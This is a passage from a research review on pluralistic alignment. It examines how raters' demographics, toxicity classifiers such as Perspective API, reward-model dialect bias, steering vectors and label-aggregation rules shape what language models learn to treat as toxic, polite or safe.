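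The best-known service of this kind is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and lets each user choose a cutoff. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to check their models' output and remove harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager interviewed in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

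An adjustable cutoff suits groups that differ only in their thresholds. But everyone who uses Perspective API gets the same weights, and outsiders can't find out whose judgments those weights reflect. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and reports that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to meet two conditions: it must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it must be likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to raters accepted either condition. In Jigsaw's early tests, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity.

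Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes, so a fixed cutoff did not always mean the same thing. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking.

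Using one classifier at several stages can hide its mistakes. If a classifier wrongly scores harmless sentences in African American English as toxic, a developer who filters training data with it will remove those sentences, and the resulting model will write less in the dialect. If the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, this loss of dialect will lower the model's toxicity score and look like an improvement.

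Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can continue to study those scores, but after the service closes they won't be able to test how the model scores new texts from another dialect or country.

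### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on different groups' ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person read five exchanges related to gender and rated the chatbot's reply in each on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Everyone received written definitions of the five qualities, and the German participants read translated exchanges.

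The paper reports that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds (odds ratio 0.82), so if 30% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 26% of men would. The analysis included an offset for each rater, but it made 70 comparisons across the five qualities, and this result (p = 0.002) would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Three other differences would still be significant: men saw less stereotypical bias than women did, people in their fifties found replies less helpful than the youngest raters did, and Black participants found replies more sensitive than White participants did. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

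Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models, each with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation. This method skips the reward model and trains a language model directly on pairs of replies. For each reply y, it calculates s(y), the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model is than the original to write y. Training then minimises:

−log σ(s(better reply) − s(worse reply))

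Each comparison between groups used the same number of ratings, pool of exchanges, rating scale and training method. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked the reply as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 replies, and their judgments matched the automated scores 85% of the time on average.

Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

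The training formula depends on a difference between two replies, so a threshold shared by a whole group should largely cancel. Differences in strictness between individuals probably don't cancel. Each person rated only five of 1,761 exchanges, drawn at random, so hardly anyone can have rated two replies to the same prompt, and the two ratings behind a pair must usually have come from different people. That adds noise but shouldn't favour either group. If the only difference were that men had a higher threshold for "toxic" than women, the two sets of models should have behaved much alike. The gaps between them suggest that men and women gave different weight to features of the replies.

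The gaps between groups could also reflect which people happened to take part. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement isn't evidence from seven independent samples of women or conservatives. The study's 138 Black participants can have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Splitting the women randomly in half and tuning a model on each half would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

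The results are also hard to interpret because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied one definition of toxicity to every model. If men and women weight the factors in toxicity differently, the judge's scores will favour the group whose weights are closer to its own. The results don't show whether men would find the models tuned on men's ratings less toxic than the others, as they should if the training had captured men's idea of toxicity. Testing this would require both men and women to rate both sets of models.

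The technical choices mattered more than the choice of group. The next table shows how much toxicity fell, compared with untuned models, under five ways of handling annotators' disagreement about an exchange.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer, at random | −0.146 |
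| Unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This could be because it supplied about three times as many training examples. But averaging, which also leaves one label per exchange, worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so majority voting probably discards useful information. With about three raters and five possible answers, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. The poor result for unanimous answers is less informative because raters disagreed on 85% of the exchanges, which left few examples.

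Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for the same ratings converted to yes or no. The conversion threw out every neutral answer, so this comparison also mixes the effects of the scale and of having less data. In both experiments, a larger reduction means that training had a stronger effect on the model. It doesn't show whether the model represents the raters more faithfully.

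Training on ratings for one label also changed behaviour that another label describes. Models tuned only on toxicity ratings improved by 0.068 on emotional awareness, not significantly less than the 0.083 gained by models tuned on emotional awareness ratings. Yet people rated about a fifth of the replies they considered emotionally aware as toxic too, so they didn't treat the two as opposites.

### Reward models and dialect

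Researchers can test a finished reward model without knowing who rated its training data. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on African American English, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse reply, and translated all the texts into the dialect using fixed rules for grammar and spelling. They checked how often each reward model still gave the better reply a higher score.

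Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average. All 17 models did worse, 12 of them significantly. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred a reply that gave out a number when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

To produce this drop, the models must have either judged the differences between replies less well, which resembles a reading difference, or penalised one reply more than the other because it contained more dialect features, which resembles a weighting difference. Subtracting the same amount from every reply in the dialect would not have lowered accuracy, because both replies in each pair were in the dialect and the subtraction would have cancelled out.

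A constant penalty does matter when a reward model compares a dialect reply with a mainstream one. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored the mainstream version of a reply higher than the dialect version, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training with these reward models would push a chatbot towards answering in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

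The translations are the main weakness of these experiments. Speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated reply uses "uploat" for "upload". A reward model might give this a lower score because it looks like a typing error, regardless of what the model had learned about the dialect. Adding an equal number of ordinary misspellings to the mainstream texts would show how much of the effect comes from apparent spelling errors alone.

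The results for human-written text support this concern. The researchers also scored 2,365 texts in the dialect, most of them tweets, against human translations into mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the dialect version and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot replies, so they aren't a fair test of how reward models work in practice either. The evidence for a general preference against the dialect is therefore mixed, and the evidence for lower accuracy comes only from the machine translations.

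### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whether reward models favour some groups' opinions over others'. The study gave seven open reward models questions from US opinion surveys, scored each possible answer, and converted the scores into shares:

share of an answer = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all answers

It then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 groups of respondents, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). It also used conversations from an international dataset, where the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model. The match varied more between reward models than between groups.

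The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models tended to match people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

The way the study turns rewards into shares may partly explain this order. The shares depend only on the gaps between rewards, and smaller gaps make the shares more equal. With two answers, a gap of 2 gives shares of 88% and 12%, while a gap of 0.2 gives 55% and 45%. A reward model with small gaps will resemble any group whose members are evenly divided, even if the model and the group favour different answers. People with extreme views are probably less divided than most. Measuring how well each group matches perfectly equal shares would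 show how much of the order comes from this effect.

Elle also tried to make the reward models match particular groups better by adding a description to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female." Three ways of adding a description had small but detectable effects (between 0.06 and 0.15), and most reward models matched the target group better without one. So a developer who has trained a reward model on one group's choices probably can't make it match another group's just by naming that group in the prompt. But most of the data date from 2024, and newer reward models may respond better to such prompts.

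### Replies too alike to reveal a difference

To train models for several countries, developers need preference data from more than one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to collect such data. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and rated replies without being told what made a reply good. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

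A slider records how strongly someone prefers a reply, but its scores are harder to compare between people because some habitually give higher scores than others. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse, so they can keep the original scores and still use rankings to remove the effect of these habits.

Before they began chatting, PRISM participants also rated how important various qualities were to them. Most agreed that facts, fluency and helpfulness mattered (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100). They were divided about whether a chatbot should reflect their values (average of 54, with a wide spread). These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular replies, so asking raters how much each quality matters to them is a poor substitute for observing their choices.

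PRISM has limits as evidence about countries. All the participants spoke English, and White, Western and educated people were overrepresented. Each prompt also had only one rater, so two countries' ratings could differ because their participants asked about different things.

Another problem is that the replies are similar. If two replies are equally friendly, friendliness adds nothing to w · (a − b), so a rater's weight on it can't affect the choice. For example, given a deferential reply, (1, 0), and one that is neither deferential nor friendly, (0, 0), Group A chooses the first with probability 0.67 and Group B with probability 0.73. Even thousands of such choices would not show that B ignores friendliness.

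Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed that this happens in practice. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot replies that reflected different values. For a user struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might offer comfort through faith and another might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored the choices on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which Saakyan and colleagues also used for their cultural zones.

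People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. On average, a set of four replies from one model included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models' replies matched 41% of people's preferences.

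That percentage probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which participants picked an ordinary reply from an existing language model instead of one of the three specially written replies. Some of the variety in participants' scores may also be noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two axes, or around seven per axis if the researchers divided them evenly. If people chose at random among the three specially written replies, their scores would vary around the middle of each axis with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither problem affects the finding that the models' replies were very similar.

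The researchers tested whether this similarity prevents learning. They took PRISM's prompts and replies and had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Models trained on these choices hardly changed. Next, they asked one language model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" and repeated the process. This time, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the originals did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference learnable, but not that this preference matches any human group's.

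They used the same method to write replies for their own dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can compare raters without differences in their prompts affecting the comparison.

### Training on a country's survey answers

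Collecting choices in dozens of countries is expensive, so Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from existing surveys of people's values. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies.

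They used the pairs to tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To test them, they gave each version 900 dilemmas and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. They then compared the average scores with those from an older survey of managers in each country. Tuning reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). GPT-5 Mini had also written some of the training data, so how it interprets these dimensions could have influenced both the training and the test.

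People from three of the countries also judged the models. They saw two replies and chose the one more typical of values in their country. The probability that they picked the tuned model's reply over the original model's was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not significantly better than chance. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the tuned model's advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

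These improvements may not be specific to each country. The five tuned models differed much less than the countries they were supposed to represent, retaining only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Tuning might mostly have moved every model in the same direction, away from values that were unusual in all five countries. Scoring the Japanese model against India's profile would test this. If its error fell nearly as much as the Indian model's, most of the Indian model's gain would not be specific to India. Training models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of comparing pairs, retained 30% of the variation, so the survey data contain differences between countries that training on pairs lost.

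## Steering vectors and labels supplied by language models

A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations to strengthen an attribute. Developers can derive it from texts that people have labelled, but they now often start with just the attribute's name and a short description, and use language models to write and rate the texts. They can therefore produce a vector for "polite" without any person rating a text for politeness, and the vector's meaning then depends on what those models generate and rate as polite.

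### From a trait name to a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2025 and called the results "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, set out the steps:

1. A language model receives the trait's name and description. It writes five pairs of opposed instructions, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. One instruction in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks the model to avoid it.
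2. The model that the developer wants to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model uses the guide to score how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100.
4. The developer averages the activations for the answers that show the trait, does the same for those that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

Some researchers also use the judge's scores to filter the answers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, kept answers that were supposed to show a trait only if they scored above 50, and answers that were supposed to avoid it only if they scored below 50. What the judge counts as showing the trait therefore affects which texts the vector comes from.

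Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to 240 traits in three open models. They drew up the list of traits and descriptions with help from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model. Their template for writing instructions includes an example pair for the trait "impolite". One instruction is to give impolite or harsh replies without softening them, and the other is to give polite and respectful replies, "even when expressing your true opinion".

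This example resembles Brown and Levinson's theory, in which politeness softens something that might hurt. It doesn't mention the listener's rank or the forms that suit that rank, which are central to Ide's account of discernment. It also contrasts politeness with rudeness, so the resulting vector may reflect avoiding insults more than the difference between a courteous reply and a plain one. The example only shows the format, and the template calls for five pairs that cover different aspects of a trait. But a model writing instructions for "polite" would probably stay close to the example.

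Which model writes the instructions doesn't seem to matter much. Feng and colleagues compared four models on a personality test with a maximum score of 10. Vectors based on instructions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.60, and those from a far smaller model with about a billion parameters scored 8.93. The vectors may still point in different directions, because a judge can give two replies the same high score for different reasons.

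### How labels determine a vector's length and direction

The invented Groups A, B and C can show what happens when a vector does come from people's labels. A and C weigh deference and friendliness equally, but C has a higher threshold for "polite", while B counts only deference. Suppose that the two features vary independently across texts, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group with weights w, scaled to a length of 1, calls a text x polite when w · x is above its threshold t. Subtracting the average of the other texts from the average of the polite ones gives:

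v = w · φ(t) / (Φ(t) · (1 − Φ(t)))

Here φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of t. The threshold appears only in the fraction, which is a single number, so changing the threshold can change the vector's length but not its direction.

Group A's threshold is 0.5, so its steering vector has length 0.352 / (0.691 × 0.309) = 1.65. Group C's threshold is 1, so its vector has length 0.242 / (0.841 × 0.159) = 1.81. The two vectors point in the same direction, and C's is about 10% longer. A developer who rescales vectors or adjusts the steering strength would remove this difference without noticing it. Group B's vector is as long as A's but points 45 degrees away from it, towards deference alone.

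Pooling equal numbers of labels from groups A and B gives a steering vector 22.5 degrees from each group's own vector. If A supplies three quarters of the labels, the pooled vector is 11 degrees from A's and 34 degrees from B's.

Moving a text one unit in a direction θ degrees away from a group's weights raises that group's politeness score by cos θ, so the same move affects groups differently depending on their angle to it.

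| Direction of steering | Gain for A and C | Gain for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's or C's vector | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| B's vector | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A and B pooled equally | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A 45-degree gap therefore does fairly little harm, since each group still gets 71% of the possible gain from the other's vector. The gap would be more serious if a group rated friendly texts as less polite, as someone might when a student jokes with a professor. If that group gave deference a weight of 0.707 and friendliness a weight of −0.707, its direction would be 90 degrees from A's. Steering with A's vector would then make replies no more polite by that group's standards. Pooling the two groups' labels would cancel out friendliness and leave a vector for deference alone.

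No amount of a feature is too much for any of these groups. Locher and Watts expect some raters to find some requests over-polite, and for those raters the strength of the steering would matter as well as its direction.

In the example, deference and friendliness were also independent. If their correlation were 0.5 instead, B's vector would be (1.65, 0.83). Steering with it would make replies friendlier, even though B doesn't care about friendliness. The angle between A's and B's vectors would shrink from 45 degrees to 18, so the vectors would be more alike than the groups' ideas of politeness are.

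Opposed instructions probably create strong correlations of this kind. A model told to be polite may add thanks, warmth and hedges together, and one told to be harsh may drop them all. Lu and colleagues found that four to seven dimensions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among the trait vectors. This suggests that many traits overlap, though the other 30% could contain the differences between, say, "polite" and "friendly". Steering can also change one trait much more than a related one. When Feng and colleagues steered a model to be more compassionate, its agreeableness score rose by about five points per unit of steering and its extraversion score by less than one.

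In a real model, two vectors can also differ for reasons unrelated to the raters. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes vectors made from the same samples but with different types of prompt. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 (angles of 86 to 31 degrees), yet they steered about equally well. A 45-degree angle between an Indian and an American vector would therefore be weak evidence that the raters differ, unless both vectors used the same prompts and the angle was clearly larger than that between vectors from two random halves of one country's raters.

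Differences in how raters read texts can also affect a vector's direction. If raters mistake African American English for rudeness, the "not polite" texts will contain more of the dialect, and the vector will steer the model away from it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) builds a vector for race from paired texts in African American English and mainstream English to test how racial cues affect models' decisions. Researchers could compare the direction of such a vector with that of a politeness vector to see whether making a model "more polite" also makes it write less in the dialect.

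### How language models rate texts

When language models supply the labels, the main question is which people's judgments those labels resemble. Feng and colleagues found that judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave steered replies scores within four points of each other on a 100-point scale. Three academics also rated 200 replies, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the scores from each of the two judge models in that comparison.

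This test could easily miss a weighting difference, because the replies came from a model steered at four different strengths. If replies differ only in how far they have moved along A's vector, A's and B's scores will correlate perfectly, even though B ignores friendliness. Comparing replies steered at the same strength would be more informative. The traits were also aspects of personality, such as "outgoing" and "careless", and three academics can't represent the range of people's views about politeness.

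Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations that 112 US raters had judged for the DICES dataset. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' average. The correlation was 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters.

GPT-4 also disagreed with the raters in a consistent way. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a sensitive matter, such as a medical or legal question. It rated another 21 unsafe that most raters considered safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased statement or responded neutrally to a hateful one. GPT-4 apparently gave more weight to prejudice than the raters did, and less to the risks of advice. Its ratings of neutral responses to hateful remarks were closer to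 those of the Nigerian and Indian volunteers in DIASAFETY-CC, who often treated a chatbot's silence as agreement.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe. Its answers were almost uncorrelated with the actual differences. Each group had so few raters that those differences were noisy, so even an excellent predictor would have looked mediocre. The study also had too few raters to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others.

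Brown and colleagues looked for such differences in four datasets with more raters, including the POPQUORN politeness ratings, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' rates of agreement with different demographic groups never differed by more than about five percentage points. The models agreed more often with White raters about politeness and offensiveness, but more often with other raters in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with a rater far better than the rater's demographics did.

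Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who use models as annotators needn't worry much about under-representing particular groups. For politeness, this conclusion applies only to the United States, where all the POPQUORN raters lived. The study also counted exact matches between a model's label and a person's, which doesn't separate how each weighs the features of an email from how strictly each scores it. College graduates gave emails slightly lower politeness scores than people with a high school education did, so a strict model would match the graduates more often even if it weighed those features quite differently.

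### Can models stand in for cultural groups?

To test this, Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict whether most people in each of their four quadrants, which group countries with similar values, would call items from DICES, CREHate and D3CODE unsafe. Two had been trained on ratings from these datasets. The other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were only told to emulate raters from each quadrant.

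The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are right with the share of unsafe items that the model finds. They compared the models with a baseline that always answers "unsafe". The models beat it on DICES and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, every model scored about the same as the baseline or lower for two quadrants: secular countries focused on survival and traditional countries focused on self-expression.

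This baseline is hard to beat on F1 score. If 60% of items are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.75. A model that correctly labels 70% of the unsafe items and 70% of the safe ones scores only 0.74, although it is right more often. Some of the correct answers also came from as few as three raters, so no model could have predicted all of them. The results support the researchers' advice not to replace human raters with models, but they don't prove that models contain no information about these groups.

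Saakyan and colleagues had slightly more success using models to find culturally sensitive items for people to rate first. These are items that probably only one quadrant would call unsafe. A trained version of Google's Gemma 3 achieved an F1 score of 0.72 at distinguishing them from items that every quadrant considered safe, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive". The model may just have learned to recognise mildly offensive text, since sensitive items are presumably more offensive on average than unanimously safe ones. A better test would compare sensitive items with equally borderline ones on which the quadrants agreed.

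Naming a group in the prompt is an obvious alternative, but it brought no dependable improvement when Elle tried it with reward models.

### A politeness corpus in three languages

People can also check what a model writes. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes the PLUM corpus of 1,500 requests in English, Hindi and Spanish. A language model drafted the requests, and native or near-native speakers revised them. The requests fall into five categories: friendly, deferential, plainly direct and two kinds of rude. The annotators agreed closely on each request's category, with an average kappa of 0.83.

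Such agreement doesn't show that the categories match what ordinary speakers mean by "polite", and the same is true of agreement reached under Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines. The categories come from English-language theories, and their boundaries are debatable. PLUM gives "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" as an example of friendly politeness, but Brown and Levinson would probably treat "could you" as a sign of reluctance to impose.

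Mehta and colleagues used the requests to test how tone affects the quality of chatbots' answers. Averaged over five chatbots, direct commands got the best answers in English, deferential requests in Hindi, and one kind of rude request in Spanish. The researchers suggest that the models have learned each culture's norms. But the scores came from automatic measures of qualities such as coherence and readability, and nobody rated how polite the requests were.

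PLUM could still be useful for research on steering. Researchers could build a vector from the polite and rude requests in each language and compare the vectors' directions, ideally with ratings from Hindi and Spanish speakers of how polite they find the requests.

### What people notice in steered text

Judge models also do most of the scoring when researchers test whether steering works. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models and found that both could be steered towards impoliteness. One of the two models scored each trait.

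Subbiah and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 features of writing in two models, with automated judges. Formal and informal tone were among the ten easiest features to steer in both models, while conditional expressions and rhyme were among the ten hardest. Many vectors that worked on short questions had less effect when the models wrote emails or summaries.

These results also suggest that a politeness vector may do little for some readers even if the labels behind it reflect their views perfectly. For example, a vector might give equal weight to formality and to softening phrases such as "if you wouldn't mind", but the model might respond mainly by becoming more formal. Readers who care most about softening would then notice little improvement.

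In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked readers what emotions they noticed in text from a steered model. They built vectors from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at different strengths. In all, 190 people rated the resulting texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy they were to understand.

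Steering clearly worked for five of the six emotions. The average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and the rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. The rating for surprise barely changed. The texts became harder to understand when steering went beyond moderate strengths.

People also noticed side effects that an automatic emotion classifier mostly missed. When the researchers steered towards fear, for example, participants also found the texts sadder, whereas the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. The classifier's scores for the target emotion still had an average correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings across the eight steering strengths. As in the *PERSONA* test, two raters' scores can correlate highly across strengths even when the raters respond to different things.

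Participants often disagreed. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Averaging ten people's ratings raised the reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87. A reliable average shows that steering had a real effect overall, but it can hide lasting differences between groups.

Diallo and colleagues had some of the data needed to look for differences between groups. All the participants spoke English as their first language. About half lived in the United Kingdom, and most of the rest in Canada, South Africa or the United States. About 62% identified with Western or European culture and 28% with African culture. The main analysis doesn't compare these groups. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed to identify the main emotion in at least three of five test passages.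 This removed careless participants, but it could also have removed people who interpret emotional language differently.

The study may also have tested by accident whether labels carry over from one population to another. The GoEmotions raters were probably English speakers in India, while the people who judged the steered texts mostly lived elsewhere. If so, the results are mildly encouraging, since the new raters recognised most of the intended emotions. But without a second vector built from British raters' labels, we can't tell how much stronger the effect would have been if the labels and the ratings had come from the same population.

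A limited search found no study that deliberately built a steering vector from one population's labels and had another population judge the steered model's output. Researchers could run such a study in two English-speaking countries. Raters in both countries would label the same replies for politeness, and the researchers would build one vector from each country's labels. They would then scale the vectors to the same length, steer the same model with each, and ask new raters from both countries which of the two resulting replies was more polite.

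If raters in the two countries weight features differently, each group should tend to prefer replies steered with its own country's vector. If they differ only in their thresholds, the two vectors should point in nearly the same direction, and neither group should have a clear preference. Repeating the comparison with vectors from two random halves of each country's raters would show how large a preference could arise by chance.

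## Choosing whose reading sets the target

If Indian and American labels produce different steering vectors, a developer who can use only one vector has to pick a country or combine the two. Developers of classifiers and reward models face the same decision, and they often make it without much thought by taking a majority vote.

A majority vote is one kind of aggregation rule, which *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) defines as a function that turns several people's judgments into a single one. Other rules take the average, lowest, or highest value. When raters disagree, the choice of rule can determine the label.

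Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply. Eighty belong to one group, and 30% of them call the reply unsafe. The other 20 belong to a second group, and 90% of them call it unsafe. That makes 24 + 18 = 42 "unsafe" votes.

| Rule | Share calling the reply unsafe | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of all raters | 42% | Safe |
| Equal weight for each group | (30% + 90%) / 2 = 60% | Unsafe |
| Unsafe if any group's majority says so | 90% in the smaller group | Unsafe |
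| The most affected group decides | 30% or 90% | Depends on who is affected |
| The user's own group decides | 30% or 90% | Depends on the user |
| A published definition decides | Not needed | Depends on the definition |

### Counting people or counting groups

A majority vote treats every rater equally, and nobody has to decide which groups exist. It works well when most disagreement is error, or when the raters are a fair sample of the people the label will affect.

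Annotators often aren't representative of the population. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that US workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often White than the population. The 80–20 split in the example might only reflect who signed up to annotate. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, White, male perspective. How often this changes a label depends on how much the groups differ, and the gaps in POPQUORN were small.

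Giving each group equal weight stops a large group from outvoting a small one. But each of the 20 raters in the smaller group then counts as much as four of the 80, so a few unusual raters among the 20 can change the result. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits the 80 raters into three age groups that each average 30%, the overall average becomes (30% + 30% + 30% + 90%) / 4 = 45%, and the reply counts as safe again even though no rating has changed.

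A compromise is to weight each group by its share of the people who will use the product. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the general formula, which in this case is:

P(unsafe) = Σ w(g) · P(unsafe | g)

Here w(g) is the weight of group g, and the weights add up to 1. The label changes to "unsafe" once the smaller group's weight exceeds one third. If that group makes up 20% of the raters but 35% of the users, weighting every user equally is enough to make the label "unsafe".

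### When any group can object

The most cautious of these rules is to label an item unsafe if a majority of any group objects. It makes sense when missing a harm is much worse than raising a false alarm, and it protects small groups without anyone having to work out whom a text affects.

Its weakness is that small groups of raters often object by chance. Suppose four groups have five raters each, and 30% of the people in every group's population would call an item unsafe. No group's true majority objects to the item. The probability that at least three of five raters call it unsafe anyway is:

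10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The probability that this happens in at least one of the four groups is 1 − (1 − 0.163)⁴ = 0.51, so the rule flags about 51% of such items by chance. A majority vote among the same 20 people would flag about 2%. With ten groups of five, the rule would flag 83%, so a developer who consults more communities gets more false alarms.

With 25 raters in each of the four groups, only 7% of these items are flagged by chance. Keeping five raters per group but requiring four objections instead of three is cheaper and lowers the figure to 12%, but it also misses more real objections. If 60% of a group's population would call an item unsafe, the chance that the group's five raters flag it falls from 68% to 34%.

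False alarms also do harm. If a developer trains a chatbot to avoid flagged replies, it may learn to refuse questions like Elena's about the winter climbing route, even from climbers who would have used the answer to stay safe. On a social platform, the rule removes posts, sometimes those of the people it is supposed to protect.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. For each of three slurs, six to nine community members read 100 posts. They decided whether a moderation system should report each post, first imagining that the post's author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't.

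For posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, the researchers compared Perspective API's "identity attack" score with the share of raters who would report the post. The two differed by 0.42 on average when raters imagined a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective's score isn't designed to predict the share of people who would report a post, so neither difference means much alone. But the scores were the same in both comparisons, so the contrast suggests that Perspective scores posts containing the word, whoever wrote them, roughly as Black raters would judge an outsider's.

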